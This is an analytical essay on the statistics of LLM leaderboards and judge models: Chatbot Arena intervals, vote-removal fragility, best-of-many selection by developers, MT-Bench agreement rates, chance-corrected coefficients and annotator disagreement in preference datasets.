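Arena's post says that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that rule A and D are tied, because both could be third, even though A's whole score interval is above D's. Score intervals are therefore better than rank spreads for comparing two models.

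### Overlapping intervals

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Suppose two scores have independent errors and the same standard error, σ. Their 95 per cent intervals overlap until the gap between the scores reaches 3.92σ. But the standard error of the gap is √2 × σ, so a gap of 2.77σ is significant at the 5 per cent level. In the table, the intervals for A and C overlap by one point, yet the 10-point gap between their scores is 2.5 times its standard error.

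Independence is itself a poor assumption, because a Bradley-Terry fit estimates all the scores together. The variance of a gap is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance depends on how the evaluator fixes the scale, since only differences between scores have meaning. With three evenly matched models, A, B and C, and 100 decisive votes on each pair, the standard error of the gap between A and B is 28 Elo points however the evaluator fixes the scale. If the evaluator sets C's score to a constant, A and B each have a standard error of 28 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A reader who ignores the correlation will calculate 40 points for the gap. If the evaluator instead fixes the average of the three scores, A and B each have a standard error of 16 points, and ignoring the correlation gives 23 points for the gap. A leaderboard could avoid the problem by publishing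 the covariances or an interval for each gap that matters.

Ranks need wider intervals than single scores do, because a model's rank depends on every other model's score, and about five of every 100 separate 95 per cent intervals will miss the true value. Chiang and colleagues therefore also calculated a joint region that contains all the scores at once 95 per cent of the time. This method is very cautious. With 50 models, such a region allows each score to be up to 8.1 standard errors from its estimate, compared with 1.96 for a single interval. Dividing the 5 per cent error rate equally among the models would require only 3.3 standard errors.

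Arena's overlap rule partly corrects for multiple comparisons. When two scores are independent and equally precise, intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. That is strict enough for about nine comparisons, but a model in a crowded part of the table has far more than nine rivals.

Bootstrap intervals for ranks are also unreliable when some models are equal. If the two best models are exactly equal, first and second place are both correct for each, so a valid interval must include both. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks 98 per cent of the time when no models were equal, but only 66 per cent of the time when some were. Their own intervals contained the true ranks at least 98 per cent of the time in both cases. Their guarantee applies to a model chosen in advance, not to one that a reader picks because it came first.

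### Two votes out of 57,477

A confidence interval shows how much a score would vary if the site collected a new random sample of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, asked how few of the existing votes someone would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every possible combination would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

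1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take the leader and its closest rival.
3. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them. Surprising results contribute most, such as a loss to a much weaker model.
4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
5. Refit the model to the remaining votes and check whether the order has changed.
6. If it has not, try the next closest rival.

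The final refit is exact, so every reported reversal is real. The method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also reverse a ranking, because some votes matter only in combination.

Huang and colleagues found that removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change the leader from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. They are inconsistent about which version led first, but GPT-4-0125-preview had lost both of the removed votes, so it must have moved from second to first. It had lost to two much weaker models, Vicuna-13B on a question about packaging Python code and StripedHyena-Nous-7B on a request for C++ project ideas. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it preferred GPT-4-0125-preview's both times.

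They ran the same check on other leaderboards and on two sports, using games between 50 NBA teams over the league's history and matches between ten leading male tennis players from 2020 to 2024. The last column gives the number of removals that changed which models shared first place when ranks came from bootstrap intervals.

| Data | Votes or matches | Removed to change first place | Share | Removed, interval-based ranks |
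|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | – |
| Chatbot Arena, judge model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 75 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | – |
| MT-Bench, people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

Ranks based on intervals were usually harder to change, but 29 votes were still enough to change one on Chatbot Arena. Such a rank changes when the end of one interval crosses the end of another, so a few votes can change it when two ends are close. On Search Arena, bringing another model into the tie for first place took fewer votes than replacing the leader.

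Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully written questions. It also covers only six models, and GPT-4 had a clearer lead over the runner-up, Claude-v1.

The percentages exaggerate the contrast between large and small datasets. In a direct comparison with 2,401 decisive votes, a lead must be about 96 votes, or 4 per cent of the total, to be statistically significant. With 57,477 votes, it must be about 470, or 0.8 per cent. A large dataset can therefore seem more fragile than a small one even when the evidence for the leader is equally strong. Dividing the number of removed votes by the square root of the total adjusts for this. On this measure, tennis and Search Arena are about equally fragile, at 0.36 and 0.39, although their percentages differ ninefold. Chatbot Arena is still the most fragile, at 0.008, and MT-Bench the least,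 at 1.6.

### How close the two leaders were

Another experiment by Huang and colleagues shows that the two GPT-4 previews were almost exactly level. In each of 100 trials, they removed a random 1 per cent of the votes. Chatbot Arena's leader lost first place in 23 trials, while the leaders of every other leaderboard and both sports stayed first every time.

Randomly removing 1 per cent of the votes typically shifts the gap between two models by only a tenth of its standard error. Such a small shift changed the leader 23 per cent of the time, so the gap must have been about 0.07 standard errors. An ordinary confidence interval would already have shown that the votes could not separate the top two models, so it is not very surprising that removing two votes could swap them. When Huang and colleagues took the second-placed model out of the data, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader.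 Without the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63.

Even 63 votes are only 0.1 per cent of the total. Confidence intervals assume that the votes are a fair sample of people's preferences, but on a public website some votes will be careless and others dishonest. Worst-case removal shows whether dropping a few dozen votes would change the result. If it would, the ranking depends on those votes being sound, however narrow its intervals are. The method also identifies the votes, so someone can read them.

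But it would be wrong to delete these votes and republish the ranking. The method looks only for votes that hurt one model, and a similar search would probably find lucky wins that helped it. Random mistakes tend to cancel out because they affect both models, so removing only those that hurt one would bias the ranking in its favour.

### Choosing the best of many entries

Intervals also assume that the score on the leaderboard is the only one its developer could have published. Singh and colleagues sampled comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and found that some developers were testing many unreleased models under anonymous labels. Google had 10, and Meta had 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. These developers could see the results privately and choose which version to release. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which also enters models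 on the site.

Choosing the highest score inflates it even if all the entries are identical. Suppose N equal models have independent, normally distributed errors. The chance that every error is below x standard errors is Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ is its density. The expected value of the largest error is therefore

N × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

The table converts this to Elo points for models that face evenly matched opponents, with no ties.

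| Equal entries | Expected excess of the best score | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard errors | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 standard errors | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 standard errors | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 standard errors | 25 points | 14 points |

Places near the top of the leaderboard are about 3 points apart, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would gain between four and seven places. A 95 per cent confidence interval around the highest score contains the true score only 78 per cent of the time with 10 equal entries, and about half the time with 27. Arena calculates rank spreads from these intervals, so the spreads are misleading too.

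Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are consistent with equal performance. That is correct, since the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who could withdraw the lower score would benefit even though the copies' ranks differed only by chance.

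Arena's objection to the paper's simulations is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1,200 and reported gains of 50 to 100 points from choosing the best. As Arena points out, the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated scores vary, and the researchers had to choose that amount. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table.

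Arena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best models, and part of the gain is real when the variants differ. Suppose the true scores of 10 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each variant has 3,000 votes. The expected best observed score is about 18 points above the average. About 13 of those points reflect a better model and 5 reflect luck.

"Better" here means more popular with Arena's voters, and developers can optimise for that. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly available version to the site and tightened its rules.

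### Fresh votes and near-copies

New votes remove the luck from a score because they are independent of the votes the developer used to choose the model. How fast they do this depends on whether the old votes still count. If the best of 27 equal models has an excess of 13 points after 3,000 private votes, another 2,000 votes will reduce it to about 8 points in a pooled score. A score based only on the new votes will have no excess.

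Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. The April 2026 policy keeps that rule and says that developers may test several variants before a release, as far as the system's capacity allows. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's reworded version of the policy, also allows this. Neither version says whether the private votes remain in the final score. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and to publish every score permanently, but Arena has done neither.

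Rules about private testing would not stop a developer from publicly releasing many near-copies of a model. Hays and colleagues show that this can improve the developer's chance of finishing first, even if every vote is honest and follows the Bradley-Terry model. Each copy receives its own random set of votes, which gives the developer another chance at first place. If 10 developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 per cent chance of winning. If one of them enters five copies against the other nine models, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36 per cent.

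To estimate the effect on real leaderboards, researchers took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths and simulated new votes. Some models rose seven or more places when their developer added a single copy of the model. The gains were largest for models with many close rivals, and on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, such as those for coding and expert questions. These simulations use the raw rank, which has no ties, so a reader who treated models with overlapping intervals as tied would see a smaller change.

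Their remedy, "You-Rank-We-Rank", requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. If a model then scores higher than any model its developer ranked above it, the site lowers its score to that of the lowest-scoring of those models. Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model, and by chance they score 1,069 and 1,052. The scores stand if the developer ranked the higher-scoring copy first; otherwise, both copies get 1,052. Since the developer can't know in advance which copy will score higher, its best score is on average no higher than if it had entered the model once.

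The method works less well when developers don't know which of their models is better, or have a reason to misreport it. For example, a developer might rank an open model above a slightly stronger closed one to protect the open model's chances on a leaderboard for open models. Hays and colleagues therefore propose a version that applies the developer's ranking only where the confidence intervals overlap, so that enough votes can override it.

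## MT-Bench: agreement between raters with and without ties

Chatbot Arena gets its votes from the public. Researchers without a popular website often use a judge model instead, and many justify this by citing *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper reported that, when ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. With ties included, both rates fall to about two in three.

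### The 2023 study

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Every question has two turns. In one question, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They form 15 pairs, which makes 2,400 possible comparisons across the 80 questions and two turns.

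The 58 human raters were mostly graduate students, and LMSYS (2023) describes them as having expertise in the questions' topics. They earned $20 for judging 20 questions. The researchers asked them to use the tie button "sparsely", so different instructions could easily have produced more ties for the same answers. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted.

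Zheng and colleagues define agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculated it once with all verdicts and once without ties. Raters who chose at random would agree 33 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

| Raters | Turn | All verdicts | Decisive verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | First | 66% | 85% |
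| Two people | First | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person | Second | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | Second | 67% | 82% |
| Claude-v1 and a person | First | 54% | 85% |

In all four comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The largest gap was 4 percentage points, with 85 per cent agreement between GPT-4 and people and 81 per cent among people. The standard error of that gap is about 2 points even if all the judgments are independent.

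Leaving out ties removes about a third of the comparisons, including many of the hardest. On the first turn, GPT-4, the human rater or both recorded a tie in 484 of 1,343 comparisons. The published percentages imply that both recorded a tie in only about a third of those 484.

Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. Claude-v1 appears as good as GPT-4 on decisive verdicts, but is 12 points worse when ties count. In a separate test with two very similar answers to each question, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders only 24 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for GPT-4. Conflicting verdicts count as ties, so the decisive-only figure omits the pairs on which a judge's verdict changed with the order.

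An even more generous rule counts a judge's ties as correct, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would reach 100 per cent agreement. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, a 2025 paper on judges that score one answer at a time, calls this "lenient" agreement and gives figures of 92.6 and 85.9 per cent, much higher than the strict ones.

The voting page in the MT-Bench study could have raised the agreement figures. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the page displayed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters found it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 per cent. Zheng and colleagues do not say whether the agreement figures use the original or revised votes. If they use revised votes, and every revised vote matched GPT-4's, the original agreement on decisive verdicts was about 77 per cent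 instead of 85. Revisions towards GPT-4 would probably have raised the agreement between people too.

### How high agreement can go

GPT-4 could reach 85 per cent agreement without judging better than a person, because a judge that always gives the majority's verdict tends to agree with individuals more often than they agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

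How often people agree with each other limits how often any judge can agree with them. If two people agree on 81 per cent of decisive verdicts, a judge that always gave the more popular verdict would match a randomly chosen person between 81 and 89 per cent of the time. The lower figure applies if people split evenly on some pairs of answers and are unanimous on the rest, and the higher one if they split in the same proportion on every pair. GPT-4's agreement with people was already within that range.

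Newer judges have hardly improved on it. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, including leading models from early 2026. The judges agreed with people on 79 to 85 per cent of the pairs that people had not called ties. On JudgeBench, whose labels mark which answer is objectively correct, the same models agreed with the labels 65 to 96 per cent of the time. Ranked by chance-corrected agreement, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A high score on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell whether an answer is right.

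### Correcting for chance

Sixty-six per cent agreement among three possible verdicts and 85 per cent among two are hard to compare, because chance alone produces different amounts of agreement. Cohen's kappa puts both on a scale where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is the raw agreement. The expected agreement, pₑ, is what two raters would reach if they kept their usual verdict frequencies but ignored the answers. It equals the product of the two raters' frequencies for each verdict, summed over all verdicts.

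The following table describes 100 invented pairs, with agreement rates close to those on MT-Bench.

| | Person: A better | Person: tie | Person: B better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: A better | 27 | 6 | 5 | 38 |
| Judge: tie | 6 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Judge: B better | 5 | 6 | 27 | 38 |
| Total | 38 | 24 | 38 | 100 |

The judge and the person agree on 27 + 12 + 27 = 66 pairs. Expected agreement is 0.38² + 0.24² + 0.38² = 0.346, so

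κ = (0.66 − 0.346) / (1 − 0.346) = 0.48

Without ties, 64 pairs remain, and the raters agree on 54 of them, or 84 per cent. Each rater now gives each of the two verdicts half the time, so expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.844 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.69. Kappa corrects for the smaller number of possible verdicts, but not for removing the pairs on which the raters agreed least.

Readers can mistake the effect of ties for the effect of chance. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. In their example, agreement was 85 per cent and kappa was about 0.48. They attribute the gap to kappa's correction for chance agreement, but their raw figure leaves out human ties, which their kappa apparently includes. With two equally common verdicts, 85 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, so chance would account for only 15 of the 37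 points in that example.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from pooling all verdicts and pairing them at random. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skipped items. It can also treat "A better" against "tie" as a smaller disagreement than "A better" against "B better".

Gwet's coefficient, AC1, has the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance. With K possible verdicts, and πₖ as the average share of verdict k across the raters,

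pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1)

This estimate falls as one verdict becomes more common, whereas the one in Cohen's kappa rises.

### When one verdict dominates

The difference matters when one model is much stronger. Suppose two raters each prefer A on 95 of 100 pairs and B on the other five, but never prefer B on the same pair. They agree on 90 pairs. Cohen's expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, slightly more than the observed 0.90, so kappa is just below zero.

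| | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pairs, with ties | 66% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Invented pairs, decisive verdicts only | 84% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| A preferred on 95 of 100 pairs | 90% | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

Both raters give A a win rate of 95 per cent, so an evaluator could use either one to decide which model is better. But the evaluator could not reliably use them to find the prompts on which A does badly, because the two raters never picked the same one.

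*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa for this reason. In one of its checks, two people agreed on 49 of 50 items from a set that deliberately contained mostly one label. If all 49 had the same label, kappa would be 0. The problem disappears when the labels are balanced. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), two people judged whether an assistant should apply a user's stored preference in different situations. The situations came in pairs, and the intended answer was yes for one and no for the other. Agreement was 99.25 per cent and kappa was 0.985. If an evaluator publishes the full table of verdicts, readers can calculate whichever coefficient they need.

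### Agreement on each pair and the right winner

All these coefficients measure whether raters give the same verdict on the same item, but a ranking depends on whether the raters' errors cancel out when added up.

Suppose most people would prefer model A's answer on 60 per cent of pairs, but each rater is hasty and goes against the majority preference 30 per cent of the time. Two such raters agree on only 58 per cent of pairs, a kappa of 0.15. Their errors lower A's expected win rate to 54 per cent, but A still leads. If the errors are independent, about 1,200 verdicts give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that lead.

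Suppose that people prefer A on 52 of 100 pairs. A judge model's choices match theirs on 90 pairs, but all ten of its errors favour B, perhaps because B writes longer answers. B then wins by 58 to 42 in the judge's results, which is the wrong outcome even though the judge's kappa of 0.80 is far higher than the hasty raters'.

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), judge models preferred search systems built on language models so strongly that they ranked every one of them above the "oracle" systems that human judgements had placed higher.

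Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that judge models tended to disagree with the human vote on the same comparisons, and that a majority vote of five judges was no better than the best single judge. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less when its bias is consistent. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time, yet favoured answers in one position 69 per cent of the time. Showing each pair in both orders cancels a preference for one position, but not a preference for long answers.

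The quality of a ranking also depends on which pairs the judge gets wrong. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) simulated judges that agreed with people equally often but made their errors on different pairs. Judges that made errors on models far apart in the ranking produced much worse rankings than those that made errors on close neighbours, though errors on close neighbours can still change which model comes first.

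On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70 per cent for closely matched models to nearly 100 per cent for the most unequal ones. The 85 per cent average therefore depends on the mix of models, which included both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained to follow instructions. Researchers comparing two versions of one alignment method are usually working with closely matched models, so 70 per cent is the more relevant figure for them.

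### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader for GDPval, which is faster and cheaper than human experts. The grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time.

These figures can't be compared with MT-Bench's 66 and 63 per cent, because GDPval gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Under that rule, agreement in the invented table of 100 pairs would be 78 per cent instead of 66.

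The five-point gap is larger than it looks because graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who gave verdicts at random in GPT-5's reported proportions, 35.5 per cent wins and 3.3 per cent ties, would agree about 53 per cent of the time. If that is typical, the experts were about 17 points above chance and the automated grader about 12, nearly a third less.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that the weakest models' work is easier to distinguish from a professional's, but chance also helps explain why agreement was highest for those models. GPT-4o won only 12.5 per cent of comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked it at random at that rate would agree about 78 per cent of the time.

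Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less suitable for GDPval because its verdicts are ordered, with a tie between a win and a loss. But both coefficients have versions for ordered verdicts. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses one of them, quadratic-weighted kappa, for a five-level score. The judge model's score matched the experts' combined label exactly on only 66.7 per cent of items, but most misses were small and the weighted kappa was 0.84. Kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90, a more useful comparison than a single human average.

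The automated grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that language models favour their own answers. If the grader does favour OpenAI's models, its errors will not cancel out in a comparison with Claude or Gemini. An evaluator would need human verdicts on some of the same work to measure and correct the bias. OpenAI still recommends human experts as the main method.

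Graders agree more when the questions are narrower. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) used GDPval's measure for pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether a report contains the correct figure. Its automated grader agreed with human experts 96.2 per cent of the time (kappa 0.91), while the experts agreed with each other 99.8 per cent of the time. The grader's agreement rate was 96 per cent of the experts' rate, but the grader disagreed with experts about 19 times as often as they disagreed with each other.

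### More than one defensible verdict

Most checks of a judge model treat the majority's verdict as correct and count any other verdict as an error. That makes little sense if reasonable people could prefer either answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking raters to select every verdict they consider reasonable (a "response set") instead of forcing them to choose one.

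A forced choice can lead an evaluator to select the worse judge. Suppose that 50 of 100 pairs have a clear winner and either verdict is defensible on the other 50, where people pick the longer answer. Judge X gets all the clear pairs right but usually prefers the shorter answer on the others, matching people on 15 of them. Judge Y gets ten clear pairs wrong but usually prefers the longer answer on the others, matching people on 40. The usual test favours Y, which agrees with people on 80 per cent of all pairs, compared with 65 per cent for X. With response sets, X gives a defensible verdict on all 100 pairs and Y on 90.

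Guerdan and colleagues tested this on five commercial language models that rated whether online comments were toxic. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34 per cent worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable ratings. The models rated single comments, so the effect may be larger or smaller for pairwise comparisons.

A tie button only partly solves the problem. A tie usually means that the rater sees no important difference between the answers, but when two verdicts are defensible, the answers may differ greatly in ways that people weigh differently. Response sets can record both situations, though the evaluator still has to decide how to count a set such as "A or B" when calculating a win rate.

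### 3,355 votes on 80 questions

The public MT-Bench data that Huang and colleagues tested contain 3,355 human votes on only 80 questions, or about 42 per question. If a physics question suits one model, that model will tend to win several of the votes on it.

Statisticians measure the cost of such clustering with the design effect. Let ρ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same question. If m verdicts each have variance σ², their sum has variance mσ² plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of verdicts. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

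(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for independent verdicts, and the second is the design effect. With 42 votes per question and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 41 × 0.1 = 5.1. The 3,355 votes carry as much information as about 658 independent ones (3,355/5.1). For a win rate near 50 per cent without ties, the margin of error grows from 1.7 to 3.8 percentage points.

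Collecting more votes on the same questions hardly helps. Doubling the votes to 84 per question would raise the effective number of votes only from 658 to about 723, and no number of extra votes could raise it above 800. Doubling the number of questions instead, with 42 votes on each, would double the effective number to about 1,316.

The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, and the right value depends on the statistic. A comparison between two of the six models uses about 224 votes on average, or 2.8 per question, so a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of only 1.2. But votes on the same two models' answers to the same question are likely to be more strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the 224 votes would be equivalent to about 118 independent votes.

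Agreements on the same question are also correlated, because some questions divide raters more than others. If the correlation is 0.1, the standard error of the gap between the agreement rates of 85 and 81 per cent rises from about 2.2 percentage points to 2.8.

Votes by the same rater are also correlated. If the 58 expert raters cast all the votes, each cast about 58 on average. A correlation of 0.05 between votes by the same rater would add 57 × 0.05, or about 2.8, to the design effect of 5.1. The effective number of votes would fall to around 420.

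Rater clustering can matter more when there are few participants. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 emotional conversations from 11 people, about 18 from each. Their main tests treat the conversations as independent, but if conversations from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the 200 would provide about as much information as 74 independent ones. As a check, they ranked the models separately for each participant. For seven of the 11, Claude Opus models were the best at predicting which answers the person preferred.

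An evaluator who resamples whole questions in the bootstrap does not have to guess the correlation. Lu and colleagues similarly resampled user preferences for *PairPref*, whose 1,227 pairs of situations come from only 45 preferences. On MT-Bench, votes share raters as well as questions, so resampling only the questions still leaves out much of the variation between raters.

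## MultiPref and HelpSteer2: why annotators disagree

MT-Bench's agreement rates show how often raters disagree, but not why. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public datasets with several human judgments on each pair of answers. They concluded that most disagreements come from differences in taste or interpretation, and that few come from raters' mistakes. If they are right, an evaluator who averages the judgments is choosing to favor some raters' preferences over others'.

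### How often raters took opposite sides

Both datasets exist mainly to train reward models. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each with four verdicts. Two come from crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Raters choose an answer or call a tie, and mark each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people score each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues turned those scores into verdicts on about 12,000 pairs, treating a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

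Raters preferred different answers, with at least one significant preference, on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. They had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Ordinary carelessness could produce figures like these. If four raters share the same preference on every pair, but each gives the wrong verdict 12 per cent of the time, they will disagree on 40 per cent of pairs. With three raters and the same error rate, the figure is 32 per cent, so part of the difference between the datasets may come from the number of raters.

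### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues listed the causes of disagreement they found in 100 pairs from each dataset on which annotators had disagreed. Three of the researchers then labelled the causes in 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to about 160.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
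| **Underspecified task** | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| **Style:** length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| **Style:** format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| **Style:** aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
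| **Style:** complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusals:** safety | Rejecting or answering a question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| **Refusals:** capability | Declining or attempting a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| **Refusals:** comply or refuse | Helping or not with a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| **Refusals:** two refusals | Two ways of challenging a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
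| **Errors** | Offering a method for finding prime numbers as the solution to a different problem | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Judge models are known to favour long answers, but the annotators disagreed about length, so no single correction for length would satisfy all of them. The refusal figures depend heavily on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, which helps explain why safety appears there and not in HelpSteer2. With 50 pairs, a frequency of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

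The table is weaker evidence against rater carelessness than it looks, because it has no category for a rater who misread the question or clicked the wrong button. "Errors" refers to mistakes in the models' answers. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a reasonable explanation for a careless verdict. Labelling the pairs on which raters agreed would have shown whether large differences in length are more common among pairs on which they disagreed.

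### Five ways to combine four raters

Suppose four raters compare methods X and Y on 100 prompts, and each rater gives the same scores on every prompt. Three slightly prefer X, scoring it 4 and Y 3. The fourth strongly prefers Y, scoring it 5 and X 1. The last column of the table gives the result under each rule.

| Rule | Two prefer A, two prefer B | Three prefer A, one prefers B | X against Y |
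|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Tie or no result | A wins | X wins every pair |
| Pool all verdicts | Half a win each | Three-quarters of a win for A | X wins 75% |
| Drop divided pairs | No result | No result | No result |
| Call divided pairs ties | Tie | Tie | 50% each |
| Average the scores | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores | Y leads, 3.50 to 3.25 |

More prompts would not settle the matter, because every prompt has the same split. Majority vote suits an evaluator who wants to know which method most people would choose. Averaging the scores accounts for strength of feeling, but it assumes that a four-point gap from one person means more than one-point gaps from three others. People use scales very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5, and the share of each expert's scores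 that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10 to 81 per cent.

The rule for combining verdicts also changes the size of a lead when everyone's preferences are equally strong. If 60 per cent of people prefer A on every pair and four random people judge each pair, pooling the verdicts gives A a win rate of 60 per cent. Majority vote gives 65 per cent if even splits count as half-wins, and 73 per cent if the evaluator drops them. *ResponseRank* uses MultiPref's official majority labels and ignores tied pairs.

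### Indifference and opposition

The half-win rule gives two models equal scores both when one rater finds their answers equally good and when two raters have opposite preferences. A developer could release either model without disappointing the rater who found them equally good. When two raters disagree, either model would disappoint one of them, but letting each user choose a style would please both.

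Reporting wins, ties and losses distinguishes indifferent raters from evenly split ones, as long as the evaluator counts individual verdicts. A hundred pairs with indifferent raters give 0 per cent wins, 100 per cent ties and 0 per cent losses, while a hundred with evenly split raters give 50, 0 and 50. An evaluator who first combines the verdicts on each pair will report 100 per cent ties in both cases. *Aligned Machine* (2026), which tests how well models judge similarity, has many such ties. Raters split exactly in half on 24.3 per cent of the pairs that several people judged. A model gets half a point for a tie.

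### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama 3 8B, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They report that the gap between the two answers' predicted rewards was similar whether raters agreed or not. For one model, which predicts HelpSteer2 scores, the average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most called a tie, and 1.22 on divided pairs. The gap on divided pairs is midway between the other two, so the model responded to disagreement a little. On pairs with strong preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34.

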